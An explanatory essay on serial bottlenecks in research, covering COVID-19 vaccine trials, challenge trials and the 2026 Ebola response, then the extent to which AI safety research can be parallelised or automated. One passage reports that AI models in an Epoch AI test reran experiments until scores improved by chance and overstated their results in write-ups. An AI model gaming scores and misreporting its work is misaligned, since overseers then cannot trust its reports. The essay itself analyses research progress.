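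A better argument for going slowly is that a faster rollout exposes more people in the weeks between the first injuries and the first warning. For Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, there were 39 cases and five deaths among people vaccinated before the pause. But the CDC estimated that resuming at half the earlier pace would prevent between 586 and 1,435 COVID-19 deaths in six months, so a slower start would probably have led to far more deaths than it prevented.

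### The loss of the placebo groups

Early authorization weakened the evidence because the trials, though they continued, gradually lost the unvaccinated groups they needed for comparison. Once a vaccine was available, volunteers who had received placebo wanted it too. Pfizer and Moderna began offering their vaccines to these volunteers soon after authorization, and Janssen planned to do the same. Some of Janssen's volunteers had already found out which injection they had received because they qualified for a rival vaccine.

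Keeping people on placebo would have been hard to justify. By 5 February 2021, 20 people in Janssen's placebo group had died, seven of them from COVID-19. Five people in the vaccine group had died, none from COVID-19.

An intact placebo group would not have revealed the rare harms, and it would have been only moderately good at finding harms that develop slowly. Suppose an illness normally strikes 1 person in 1,000 each year, or 22 people in a group of 22,000. If the vaccine raised the risk by half, the vaccine group would have 33 cases after a year and the placebo group 22. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in that direction, about 9 percent of the time. If the vaccine doubled the risk, the difference would be easy to detect.

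When a harm appears soon after vaccination, researchers can study it well without an unvaccinated group, by comparing the same people's health in the weeks just after the injection and in later weeks. This doesn't work for an illness that develops gradually, so researchers have to compare people who chose vaccination with people who refused it. The two groups may differ in age, health and many other ways.

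Some statisticians proposed a compromise called a blinded crossover. Everyone in the trial would get a second course of injections, with vaccine for those who had received placebo and placebo for those who had received vaccine, and nobody would know which course was which. All the volunteers would end up vaccinated, and researchers could still compare early and late vaccination to see how quickly protection faded. But they would no longer have an unvaccinated group, so a slow harm that affected both groups equally would still go unnoticed. Janssen chose a simpler plan. It would tell volunteers what they had received and offer the vaccine to those on placebo. It encouraged all the volunteers to stay in the study for up to two years.

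## Steps that money could not shorten

Janssen hoped to follow its volunteers for up to two years, and more money could not have produced the second year's data sooner. A step like this is a serial bottleneck, meaning that it has to wait for something else to finish and extra money or people can't shorten it. Once OWS had paid to run other work in parallel, serial bottlenecks took up most of the remaining time.

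### Four kinds of wait

Some delays in the vaccine trials were biological. Pfizer's volunteers received their two doses 21 days apart, and Moderna's received theirs 28 days apart. Immunity then took time to build, so Pfizer started counting cases 7 days after the second dose and Moderna 14 days after. A volunteer therefore could not contribute to the main result until at least 28 days after the first dose in Pfizer's trial and 42 days in Moderna's, and hiring more staff could not shorten that wait.

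A trial also has to wait for people to fall ill. Money can shorten this wait by paying for more volunteers, because twice as many produce cases about twice as fast. A trial that needs six months to collect its cases from 35,000 people would need about three with 70,000, though it would also need more clinics and twice as much vaccine. But a larger trial can't show any sooner how long protection lasts, because following twelve times as many people for one month doesn't show whether it lasts a year.

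A company with ten tanks can make ten batches at once, but the first batch is ready no sooner than with one tank. In 2026 the Serum Institute of India took 14 days to make enough drug substance for the first trials of a new Ebola vaccine. *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* (Lurie and Kelland, 2026) credits that speed partly to earlier investment. The standard sterility test takes another 14 days, because laboratory staff have to wait to see whether any microbes grow. If a batch fails, the company has to start again.

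Some ideas depend on earlier ideas. Researchers can't improve a protein's shape, for example, until someone has worked out what that shape is. The wait for earlier discoveries is the hardest to plan for, because researchers often don't know how many steps lie ahead or which will fail.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose a project would take one worker 100 days, and half of the work can be shared while the other half must be done in sequence. Ten workers would finish the shared half in 5 days, so the project would take 55 days. A hundred workers would finish that half in half a day, so the project would take 50.5 days. No number of workers could bring the total below 50 days, so adding people can at most double the speed.

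This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about machines with many processors. In general:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ n)

where s is the serial share of the work and n is the number of workers.

| Serial share | 2 workers | 10 workers | 100 workers | Unlimited workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 times faster | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 25% | 1.6 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4 |
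| 10% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |

The large-scale part of Pfizer's vaccine trial began on 27 July 2020, and the FDA authorized the vaccine 137 days later.

| Part of the 137 days | Days | Could money have shortened it? |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the doses | 21 | No |
| Two months of follow-up | 61 | No, though the FDA could have asked for less |
| Extra time because volunteers joined gradually | 28 | Yes, with more clinics |
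| From reaching the two-month median to applying | 6 | Slightly |
| FDA review | 21 | Perhaps, with more reviewers |

By this stage, more money could not have saved much time. If Pfizer had enrolled everyone on the first day, it would have saved 28 days and finished about 1.3 times faster. If the steps in the last three rows had taken no time, the vaccine would still have needed 82 days, so it could have been finished at most about 1.7 times faster.

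The law assumes the order of the work is fixed, but the biggest time savings in 2020 came from changing that order, as when companies built factories during the trials instead of after them. Someone trying to speed up a project should therefore ask first whether each step has to wait for the one before it, and then how many people to add.

#### When extra people slow the work down

Amdahl's law is also optimistic, because it holds only if new workers are useful at once and take up none of the others' time. Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, wrote in his 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month* that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later". Experienced staff have to stop and train the newcomers, somebody has to divide the work again, and more people have to keep each other informed. Doubling a team from ten people to twenty raises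 the number of pairs who might need to talk from 45 to 190.

Suppose five people have eight days of work left and their manager adds five more. For the first ten days, the newcomers produce nothing and take up half of the original team's time. The original five would have finished on day 8, but the larger team finishes halfway through day 12. If 30 days of work had been left, the larger team would have finished on about day 22. On these assumptions, adding people saves time only if the original team has more than 15 days of work left.

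Brooks admitted that his law was a gross oversimplification, and the example shows that hiring early can help a lot. The result also depends on whom a manager hires. Emergent took on inexperienced temporary workers, whereas Moderna hired manufacturers whose staff already knew how to run a plant. Paying an organization that is already running avoids much of the delay that Brooks described.

### The research that came before 2020

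In 1990 researchers injected messenger RNA into mice, and the animals' muscles made the protein it encoded. But the body treats foreign RNA as a sign of infection. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed that a chemical change to the RNA made this reaction much weaker. RNA also breaks down quickly and needs protection on its way into cells. In 2018 the FDA approved the first drug that delivers RNA in droplets of fat.

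The other line of research concerned the shape of the protein that the vaccine would teach the immune system to recognize. Many viruses have a surface protein that changes shape as the virus enters a cell. The most useful antibodies often recognize the earlier shape, so researchers wanted to keep the protein in that shape. In 2013 they did this with respiratory syncytial virus, a common cause of lung infections in infants, and a vaccine based on the result later produced stronger immune responses in a phase 1 trial. They then worked out the structure of the spike, the surface protein of coronaviruses, on one that causes colds. By 2017 they had found that replacing two of the spike's building blocks with proline, a stiffer one, stabilized it. The same two changes also stabilized the spikes of the viruses that cause SARS and MERS.

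When the sequence of the COVID-19 virus appeared on 11 January 2020, years of earlier work let researchers quickly compare it with those of older coronaviruses and see where to put the two prolines that stabilize the spike protein. Five of the six OWS vaccines used the stabilized spike.

The stabilized spike probably made several vaccines better, but developers could have started just as early without it. AstraZeneca's vaccine worked with an unstabilized spike. CureVac's vaccine fell short of the FDA's efficacy threshold even though its spike included the two stabilizing prolines.

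The messenger RNA work had a larger effect on the date of the first authorization. The first vaccine of another type to get an emergency use authorization was Johnson & Johnson's, 11 weeks after Pfizer's. Without the two messenger RNA vaccines, the FDA might have moved faster on AstraZeneca's, which Britain authorized on 30 December, so the first American authorization might have come between 3 and 11 weeks later than it did. The loss of supply would have been far worse than the delay, since Pfizer and Moderna made more than 90 percent of the doses Americans received.

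*Towards the rapid and systematic assessment of vaccine technologies* (Kubicek-Sutherland, McMahon and colleagues, 2026) warns that this combination of old research and urgent effort may be hard to repeat. It recommends that laboratories publish more of their failures and measure immune responses in comparable ways. This might stop researchers from spending years on a step that someone else already knows won't work, though one idea would still have to follow another.

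### The 2025 decision to wind down messenger RNA projects

On 5 August 2025, HHS announced that BARDA would end 22 messenger RNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million and start no new ones. HHS allowed a few late-stage contracts to finish and did not restrict other uses of the technology. Three months earlier, it had revoked a contract of nearly $600 million with Moderna for a bird flu vaccine, according to The Cancer Letter's *HHS halts nearly $500M in mRNA-related vaccine contracts*.

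Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, said the data showed that these vaccines "fail to protect effectively against upper respiratory infections like COVID and flu". He said the money would go to safer and broader vaccines, and the department named whole-virus vaccines as one example. Healthcare Purchasing News' *HHS Announces Wind-Down of mRNA Vaccine Development Activities* (2025) reports that scientists consider Kennedy's claim about effectiveness unsubstantiated. BioPharm International (2025) reported that Jerome Adams, surgeon general during Trump's first term, said lives would be lost because of the decision.

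Pfizer's vaccine prevented 91 percent of cases over six months in its trial, so it is hard to say that it failed to protect people, though Kennedy was right that protection fades and the virus mutates. Outside advisers to the FDA have since unanimously supported Moderna's flu vaccine.

His argument also leaves out much of the reason for keeping the technology ready. Developers can design a messenger RNA vaccine from a genetic sequence and make it without growing anything in cells, so they can begin soon after an outbreak starts. But whole-virus vaccines can also be quick to develop. China's Sinovac began a phase 3 trial of one in Brazil in July 2020, the same month that Pfizer and Moderna began theirs, and reported efficacy of about 50 percent.

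By a rough calculation, the cancelled projects had to save only about six days to justify spending $500 million. Speeding up vaccination by a month was worth $130 billion during COVID-19. If there was a 1 in 50 chance that the country would need the projects in an equally costly pandemic, the expected value of saving a month was $2.6 billion.

These particular projects might not have saved six days. Companies and other countries still pay for messenger RNA research, and the replacement projects may also prove useful, so the loss is the difference in value between these projects and their replacements. But HHS justified the decision by how well the vaccines prevent infection, and did not address in its announcement how much slower the next response might be.

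### Deliberately infecting volunteers

In spring 2020 several researchers proposed human challenge trials to avoid the wait for infections. In these trials, researchers vaccinate healthy volunteers and then deliberately expose them to the virus. They need a few hundred people instead of tens of thousands, and they know exactly when each person was exposed. Rosenheck (2022), in *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies*, recounts that the boldest proposal would have replaced phase 3 and brought a vaccine forward by months. Others wanted to use the trials to choose which vaccines to advance to phase 3, or to decide when to expand production.

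*The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines* (Grigoryan and Pulendran, 2020) describes an earlier study in which researchers deliberately exposed 15 volunteers to a coronavirus that causes colds, and 10 became infected. Nine of those 10 returned a year later to be exposed again, and six were reinfected. The researchers could choose when to expose people to the virus, but they still had to wait a year to learn whether immunity lasted that long.

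#### The objections

The obvious objection to infecting volunteers is the danger. In March 2020, data from China suggested that about 0.03 percent of infected young people died and 1 percent went to hospital. For 200 infected volunteers, those rates imply two expected hospital stays and about a 6 percent chance of at least one death. Better data and careful selection of volunteers later lowered the estimates. Rosenheck puts a healthy 30-year-old's risk at 1 in 250,000 for death and about 1 in 4,900 for going to hospital. With 200 such volunteers, the chance of any death falls to about 1 in 1,250. Meanwhile, doctors were learning that some people stay ill for months, a risk that was much harder to estimate.

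Results from young, healthy people might not apply to older people, who most needed the vaccine. Ethicists worried about pay, consent, and who would provide medical care afterwards. Officials also feared that a single death could damage public trust in vaccines and medical research.

#### Why phase 3 finished first

Challenge trials also require preparatory steps that must happen in sequence. Researchers have to choose a strain of the virus, manufacture it to medical standards, find somewhere to isolate the volunteers and get approval. Then they have to run a first study to find a dose that reliably infects people. In 2020, estimates of how long this preparation would take ranged from a few months to more than a year.

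The British government went furthest with human challenge trials, providing £33.6 million. Its vaccine taskforce asked a group to explore the idea in May 2020, and researchers infected the first volunteers in March 2021, after the FDA had authorized three vaccines. NIH ordered a strain of the virus for such trials in August 2020 but didn't have it until after the first authorizations. Johnson & Johnson also paid for a strain, because it had started late and feared that infections would run out before its phase 3 trial finished. Infections rose instead, and the company had its phase 3 results before the strain was ready.

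An earlier start would hardly have sped up authorization unless the FDA had also relaxed its safety rule. If everything had been ready on 27 July, volunteers would have needed 28 days for two doses of Pfizer's vaccine to take effect and perhaps two weeks of observation after exposure. Researchers could then have had an efficacy result in early September, two months before Pfizer's announcement, and governments and manufacturers could have used it in their planning. But authorization would still have had to wait for the two months of safety follow-up that the FDA wanted, which Pfizer didn't have until 14 November, ten days after it had enough cases.

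The case for preparing a challenge trial as insurance is much stronger. If lockdowns had nearly stopped the virus, an ordinary trial might never have had enough cases, and even some sceptics accepted that deliberate infection would then be the best option. Supporters argued, as Rosenheck notes, that the world was lucky. They were right, and £33.6 million was a small price for the insurance.

### A vaccine in 100 days

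In 2021 the G7 countries adopted the 100 Days Mission, and the G20 endorsed it later that year, according to Devex. The aim is to have tests, treatments and vaccines available within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat. The first COVID-19 vaccine took 335 days from publication of the virus's genetic sequence to emergency use authorization.

Because these waits come one after another, this target is very hard to reach with the evidence the FDA required in 2020. Moderna took 65 days to go from the sequence to its first injection. Two doses 28 days apart and two months of follow-up add 89 days, for a total of 154, even if the company skips the smaller trials and enrols every volunteer on the first day. A one-dose vaccine would still need about 126 days.

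Most of the work has to happen before the outbreak. If developers have already tested a vaccine against a related virus, and researchers know what level of antibodies protects people, a regulator might allow emergency use based on antibody levels and the vaccine platform's safety record. That evidence would be weaker than a phase 3 trial provides, but it could still be a reasonable basis for vaccinating people in great danger, such as nurses in an Ebola ward, while an efficacy trial continues.

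#### The 2026 Ebola outbreak

On 15 May 2026 the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, one of four viruses known to cause Ebola disease in people. No licensed vaccine existed for it. Gavi's *Can two new vaccines help turn the tide against Bundibugyo Ebola?* explains that researchers had considered Bundibugyo rare and concentrated on the Zaire virus, which causes most Ebola outbreaks.

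CEPI signed its first vaccine contracts within two weeks. Researchers injected the first phase 1 volunteers 80 days after the country reported its first case, less than half the time this took in the West African epidemic of 2014–16. But on day 100 there was still no approved vaccine. An efficacy trial of Ervebo, the existing vaccine against the Zaire virus, began in October to test whether it also protected people against Bundibugyo. Oxford's vaccine, the first designed for Bundibugyo, joined the trial on 30 November, 199 days after the declaration. By 29 November, the country had recorded 12,366 confirmed cases and 6,082 deaths, according to Xinhua's *First vaccine targeting Bundibugyo Ebola virus enters efficacy trial in DR Congo* (2026).

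The Bundibugyo vaccine effort compares less favorably with 2020 than with West Africa. Moderna gave its first injection in 2020 after 65 days and began its efficacy trial about four months later. The Bundibugyo developers took 80 days and then about four months for the same steps, even though both vaccines designed for the virus, Oxford's and a messenger RNA vaccine from Moderna, use platforms already tested through billions of COVID-19 doses. But they had much less money and were preparing a trial in the middle of a deadly outbreak.

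The trial shortens one of the waits by enrolling contacts of confirmed cases. They are more likely to fall ill than the general public, so the trial should need fewer volunteers to get an answer. The Serum Institute has already made about 620,000 doses of Oxford's vaccine without waiting for that answer, according to CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026). The US State Department helps fund the CEPI programme paying for both vaccines, so the American government is again supporting messenger RNA vaccine development a little over a year after HHS began to withdraw from it.

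Lurie and Kelland, who work for CEPI, conclude that the 100-day goal is within reach. They were also appealing for $128 million to keep the programme on track. The outbreak supports the more modest claim that 100 days is enough to get a new vaccine into its first human trials. To have one ready for use by then, researchers would probably have had to finish those trials before the outbreak. *Balancing Innovation and Equity* estimates that a vaccine's early stages cost $31 million to $68 million, so doing this in advance for one Bundibugyo vaccine would have cost at most about half of what CEPI was asking for.

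Funding for such preparation has become less secure. According to the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *Fifth Implementation Report* (January 2026), budget cuts and the closure of major US programmes have disrupted work on vaccines, tests and treatments. Health Policy Watch summarizes the report as finding that the 100-day target is not possible in many areas. In September 2026, Ethiopia, Norway and the United Kingdom pledged $240 million towards CEPI's plan for 2027 to 2031 (CEPI, 2026). That is about half the value of the projects HHS ended.

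## How much of AI safety research can be done in parallel

AI safety research also includes both work that many people can do at once and work that has to be done in order, and researchers disagree about the proportions. They try to establish whether an AI system will do what its developers intend, including in situations they never tested, and whether people could notice and stop it if it didn't. Much of the work concerns alignment, which means getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intended.

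Suppose a researcher thinks a change in training would make a chatbot less likely to deceive its users. Before the change protects anyone, it has to go through roughly these steps.

| Step | Do more people or computers help? | What the step has to wait for |
|---|---|---|
| Forming the idea | Partly, since more people try more ideas | Earlier ideas and results |
| Experiment | Yes, many versions can run at once | The previous result, if the next version builds on it |
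| Replication by others | Yes | A finished result and access to the model |
| Tests on larger models | Partly | A larger model to test |
| Adoption by AI companies | Little | The next training run or release, and a decision to accept any cost |

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes the early steps as a slow loop limited by researchers' time. Someone proposes a method, runs the experiment, and checks that the fix works in new situations without making the model worse at other things. The later steps involve a wait, much like the follow-up in a vaccine trial, because no amount of money lets a researcher test a method today on a model that will be trained next year.

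### Soares's argument about time

In 2022 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, argued that the slow steps will decide whether alignment succeeds. He was answering researchers at AI companies who defended their work by saying that it made AI more capable but advanced safety even more. His argument has four premises:

1. The decisive part of alignment is theoretical, and each piece of it takes years of consecutive thought.
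2. Adding researchers does little to make those pieces go faster.
3. Most of this thinking has to happen before AI matches people across most tasks, because only a few years at best will remain afterwards.
4. Research that makes AI more capable brings that date closer.

If all four are true, work that speeds up both fields is a bad trade, because it adds to the kind of safety research that more people could have done anyway and uses up time that money can't replace.

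Soares illustrates this with invented numbers. Alignment needs 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of those in separate five-year pieces, but the other 100 consist of four pieces that each take one person 25 years. Four people would spend 25 years on the long pieces, and in that time another 36 could finish everything else. Adding a forty-first researcher would not make the work finish sooner. If human-level AI is 26 years away, the team finishes with a year to spare. If capabilities research then brings the date forward by two years, the team is a year late, even if that research also completed all the shorter pieces.

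The evidence that some pieces of research take a long time comes from the history of science. Soares points to Albert Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry. He thinks each needed someone to withdraw for years and rework the basic concepts. He also thinks fields often begin with slightly wrong concepts, which a new generation learns well enough to replace. If alignment needs three rounds of this, five years won't be enough, no matter how many people work on it.

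Soares supports the second premise from experience. He says that talented researchers who arrive with a strong view of the problem usually start a new direction instead of speeding up an existing one. He tried several ways of getting such leaders to work in the same direction and failed. He guesses that good support staff could make a leader of this kind about twice as fast.

This evidence is thin because it comes from one observer of a field that was then very small. New directions can also help even if they never merge. If each takes between 20 and 40 years, with every duration equally likely, one direction takes 30 years on average, but the fastest of ten takes about 22. If each direction has only a one in ten chance of leading anywhere, ten independent ones have a 65 percent chance of producing at least one success. OWS backed six vaccines for the same reason. Soares accepts that more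 directions help a little, but in this example adding more can't reduce the time below 20 years.

### The case that the work divides well

Paul Christiano, who helped develop training language models on human feedback, does not think safety work is unusually hard to divide among researchers. He sees it as similar to other technical research, where some of the thinking is slow but a great deal of the work goes faster with more people.

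Soares's examples are nearly all from mathematics and theoretical physics, which critics consider unusually serial. Engineering often speeds up a lot in wartime, when governments assign many people to it. Soares's defenders reply that engineers need a well-specified problem, and that nobody yet knows how to align a very capable system even in principle. They agree that a large workforce could help once someone knows how.

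Much safety research today is experimental, and Soares accepts that this kind of work is easier to divide among researchers. Many people can observe how current models behave, write tests for bad behaviour, or study the computations inside a model. He says enough researchers with good tools might understand an artificial mind fairly well, though he doubts this will happen in practice.

A harder question for his argument is whether a year of research now is worth as much as a year spent studying a more capable system. One critic points to image-recognition networks. The patterns a small network learns from handwritten digits are hard to interpret, but people can make sense of many of the patterns in a larger network trained on varied photographs. Researchers who had only the small network might have concluded that interpreting networks was hopeless. Similarly, vaccine researchers could study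 older coronaviruses before 2020, but they couldn't design a vaccine against a virus they had never seen.

The disagreement also depends on what counts as success. If safety requires a complete theory that holds for any level of intelligence, the long pieces of work Soares describes probably exist. If developers need only methods good enough for the next model, which can then help with the one after it, each piece may be short. The pieces would still have to be done in order, each in time for the model that needs it. AI companies now seem to work more like this, though that doesn't make the approach safe.

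### Many copies of an AI researcher

AI might do some of the slow thinking. In 2023 Lukas Finnveden, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated how much safety research a cautious AI developer could do if it were some months ahead of its rivals, stopped making its models more capable, and used all its computers for alignment.

He imagined a model trained for a year on a quarter of the world's AI chips. Those chips could then run enough copies of the model to produce about 20 million tokens (word fragments) a second. He assumed that 100 tokens, split into ten parallel streams of ten, would do as much for alignment as one second of a human researcher's work. Each stream produces about 50 tokens a second.

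If a second of human thought is equivalent to 10 tokens, a copy generating 50 tokens a second has five times a person's serial speed. It also works 24 hours a day instead of eight, so it does 15 months of a person's work in one month.

Dividing 20 million tokens by 100 gives a total output equal to that of 200,000 people working around the clock, or 600,000 working eight-hour days. That is the same as 40,000 researchers who each work 15 times faster than a person. Finnveden's figure is 15,000 researchers, apparently because he counted the longer working day in the speed but not in the total. With either figure, the developer gets tens of thousands of researcher-years for every month of its lead.

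These two numbers do very different things to Soares's example.

| Who does the work | Five-year piece | 25-year piece |
|---|---|---|
| A human researcher | 5 years | 25 years |
| An AI researcher at 15 times human speed | 4 months | 20 months |
| The same, with people doing a tenth of each piece at normal speed | 9.6 months | 4 years |

A developer with a six-month lead could finish all the five-year pieces but none of the long ones. Finnveden also considers a model trained with 1,000 times as much computing over four months, which would let the developer run about 100 times as many copies. The times in the table would stay the same, because running more copies doesn't make each copy think faster.

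The last row applies Amdahl's law, and Finnveden lists human supervision as a serious weakness of the plan. If the methods depend on people checking the work, those people may be too few and too slow. He also says he more or less made up the figure of 100 tokens, and he expects AI to become good at some research tasks long before others. The lead would disappear if someone stole the model. Since the calculation uses the whole training cluster to run the researchers, it leaves no computers for their experiments.

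### Automated safety research in 2026

Researchers have since begun testing parts of this idea. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* described an experiment in which the company had copies of its model Claude study how a weak AI model can teach a stronger one. The problem is a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. A score of 0 means the stronger model does no better than its weak teacher, and a score of 1 means it does as well as it would with perfect teaching.

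Human researchers scored 0.23 after seven days on a problem that people in the field take seriously. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 after five more days, according to the summary *Autonomous Claude Researchers Unlock Near-Full Model Potential in Lab*. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* puts the cost at about $18,000 in tokens and model training.

The nine copies of the model converged on the same ideas unless they were given different starting directions. This is a little like funding six vaccines on one platform, where the funder gets fewer independent attempts than it pays for. But overly specific instructions made the copies' results worse.

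In August, Chen and colleagues, working in an Anthropic fellowship programme, went further by having a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, look for ways to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception, flattery and privacy violations. For each failure, the automated researcher searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a model for about 30 minutes on a single processor, and tried to improve its scores on public safety tests. The best methods reduced all ten failures with little loss of ability elsewhere. They also worked on a test the automated researcher hadn't trained against, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

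Twenty-eight experienced human researchers had up to eight hours each to develop methods for the same tests, and their methods did worse than the best automated ones. Starting the automated researchers with human ideas did not improve the results. The experiment shows that AI can now propose, test and refine fixes for this kind of failure without much help. It doesn't establish that Claude is the better researcher in general, because eight hours is very little time for a research project and Chen and colleagues compared people with the best of the automated methods.

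Adding copies of an automated researcher doesn't increase the number of training runs that can be done in sequence. With the half-hour run, one copy could do at most 48 a day, each building on the last. A hundred copies could do 4,800, but still only 48 in sequence. This limit hardly matters when runs are so short. If each run took a month, a hundred copies could try a hundred ideas in that month but would get only 12 chances a year to learn from the results.

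Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly because good tests for them already existed. They contrast these failures with tasks such as finding out what a model knows but doesn't report, where people can't reliably score an answer. Anthropic's announcement of the results, *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging". The experiments therefore provide the most evidence about the part of the field that was already easiest to divide.

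#### Ideas and judgment

AI does worse when it has to come up with something new. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave two models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours of processor time each to invent a better way to train a model after its initial training. Epoch AI compared the results with a method that people had recently published and neither model had seen.

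After Owen and Bye adjusted for its slower training, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved at most 15 percent of the human method's gains, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until they got better scores by chance, and they overstated the results in their write-ups. The trustworthiness of automated results is a separate problem, but it also slowed the work here because people had to check everything.

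Newer models still couldn't match the published method, even though they had probably seen it during training. GPT-6 Astra came closest, by partly rebuilding the method. So carrying out a known idea was also a bottleneck. This was only one task, and not a safety task, but an alignment researcher would take the same steps. AI has improved quickly since then, so the 15 percent figure may soon be out of date.

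In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, found a similar pattern across a wider range of tasks. They measure a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks the model completes with a 50% success rate. On mostly software tasks, the horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

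If that trend held, it would take roughly two and a half years for models to reach tasks of about 10,000 hours, or five years of full-time work, and less than another year to reach the 25-year tasks. But this extrapolates far beyond the data, and Soares's long pieces are the kind of work whose answers nobody can easily check.

METR also gave models tasks that depend on judgment. One was to design new tests of AI systems, a common job in safety research. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues report that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, so these weaknesses may be temporary. For now, models are weak in areas close to the abilities that Soares thinks matter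 most.

### Is AI speeding up research overall?

An AI that speeds up one step may not speed up the whole project. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research and development from start to finish, even though AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code. Google's internal measure of model ability had risen at a steady rate, and a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes.

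These findings are compatible. If writing code takes up 30 percent of a project's time and AI makes that part instant, the project finishes only 1.4 times faster, because people still have to decide what to try, wait for training runs and interpret the results.

A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google DeepMind's chief, said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent progress (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). That is hard to reconcile with the October finding unless things changed quickly or he meant something looser than a measured speed-up. The report behind the October finding deserves more weight than an interview, at least for the period it covers.

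Anthropic seems to have had a different experience. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR investigated the company and estimated that its models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. METR saw no bottleneck that would clearly stop a further speed-up. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the investigators had found most informative. Outsiders therefore can't check how strong the case is.

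If the estimate is right, AI must be helping the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the reasoning. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, alongside more computing power, so they would have to improve perhaps two to three times faster to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms in turn takes both labour and computers for experiments. If the two matter equally, then:

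speed of discovery = √(labour × computing for experiments)

With the same computers, a two- to threefold gain in speed therefore needs four to nine times as much labour. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises Cotra's estimate to about ten times as much. Anthropic's staff had informally reported about twelve times. This agreement gives the estimate some support, but staff reports are weak evidence and Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain.

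Safety research needs experiments too. If the same formula applied, ten times as much labour with no extra computers would make it only about 3.2 times faster. Theoretical work would gain more, but only if AI were good at it.

Cotra also separates speed from headcount, as Finnveden did. A tenfold gain is more like each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Giving every researcher a team of ten would achieve less, because ten people don't get ten times as much done. Anthropic probably couldn't have achieved a tenfold gain by hiring any number of people.

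Direct measurements of how much AI speeds up research are rare, partly because many software developers now refuse to join a study that might make them work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing two models. Participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-times speedup. This was a pilot with one task, and a script's running time is very easy to measure. The difference might be much smaller for a task such as deciding which alignment problem to work on.

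Faster AI progress also shortens the time available for safety research. In Soares's example, doubling the pace of AI research would bring human-level AI in 13 years instead of 26. Safety researchers would then have to do the parts of their work that take 25 years nearly twice as fast to finish in time. AI that made each researcher think ten times faster would be more than enough, but having ten times as many researchers would not be. The 2026 experiments show large gains on tasks with a clear score, and much smaller gains on the open-ended thinking that Soares expects to take 25 years.

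## What money could speed up in AI safety research

Safety researchers wait for grants, chips, access to companies' models and colleagues who know the field. These waits look more like the ones OWS paid to remove than waiting for an idea does, and money does little to speed up ideas. The same four conditions apply: the wait guards against wasted money rather than weak evidence, the thing bought can arrive in time, someone independent applies a threshold set in advance, and the delay does more harm than the expected waste.

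The cost of delay is harder to estimate than it was in 2020, because nobody knows what it is worth to get safety research done a month earlier. World output is more than $100 trillion a year. If getting a result a month sooner cut the chance of losing one year's output by one in a million, that month would be worth $100 million. Most of the purchases below would then be bargains, but the one-in-a-million figure is invented, and getting a result early is worth nothing if no developer uses it.

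### Many research bets at once

In July 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, launched the Alignment Project with about £15 million from governments, companies and charities. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that more than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60. By then, new partners had raised the total to £27 million, or about £450,000 per project.

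The projects have little in common. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying incentives for AI systems, including what changes when a system is designed to forget. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose outcomes should be easier to predict.

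This variety matters more than the number of projects. If each of the 60 had an independent 3 percent chance of an important success, the chance of at least one would be 84 percent. If they came in ten groups of six that always succeeded or failed together, it would be 26 percent. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which announces a $7.5 million grant to the project, similarly argues for research that differs from the companies' own, because today's main methods may stop working on more advanced systems. At the average grant size, OpenAI's money paid for about 12 more projects. OpenAI let AISI choose them, whereas OWS had the final say over the trials it funded.

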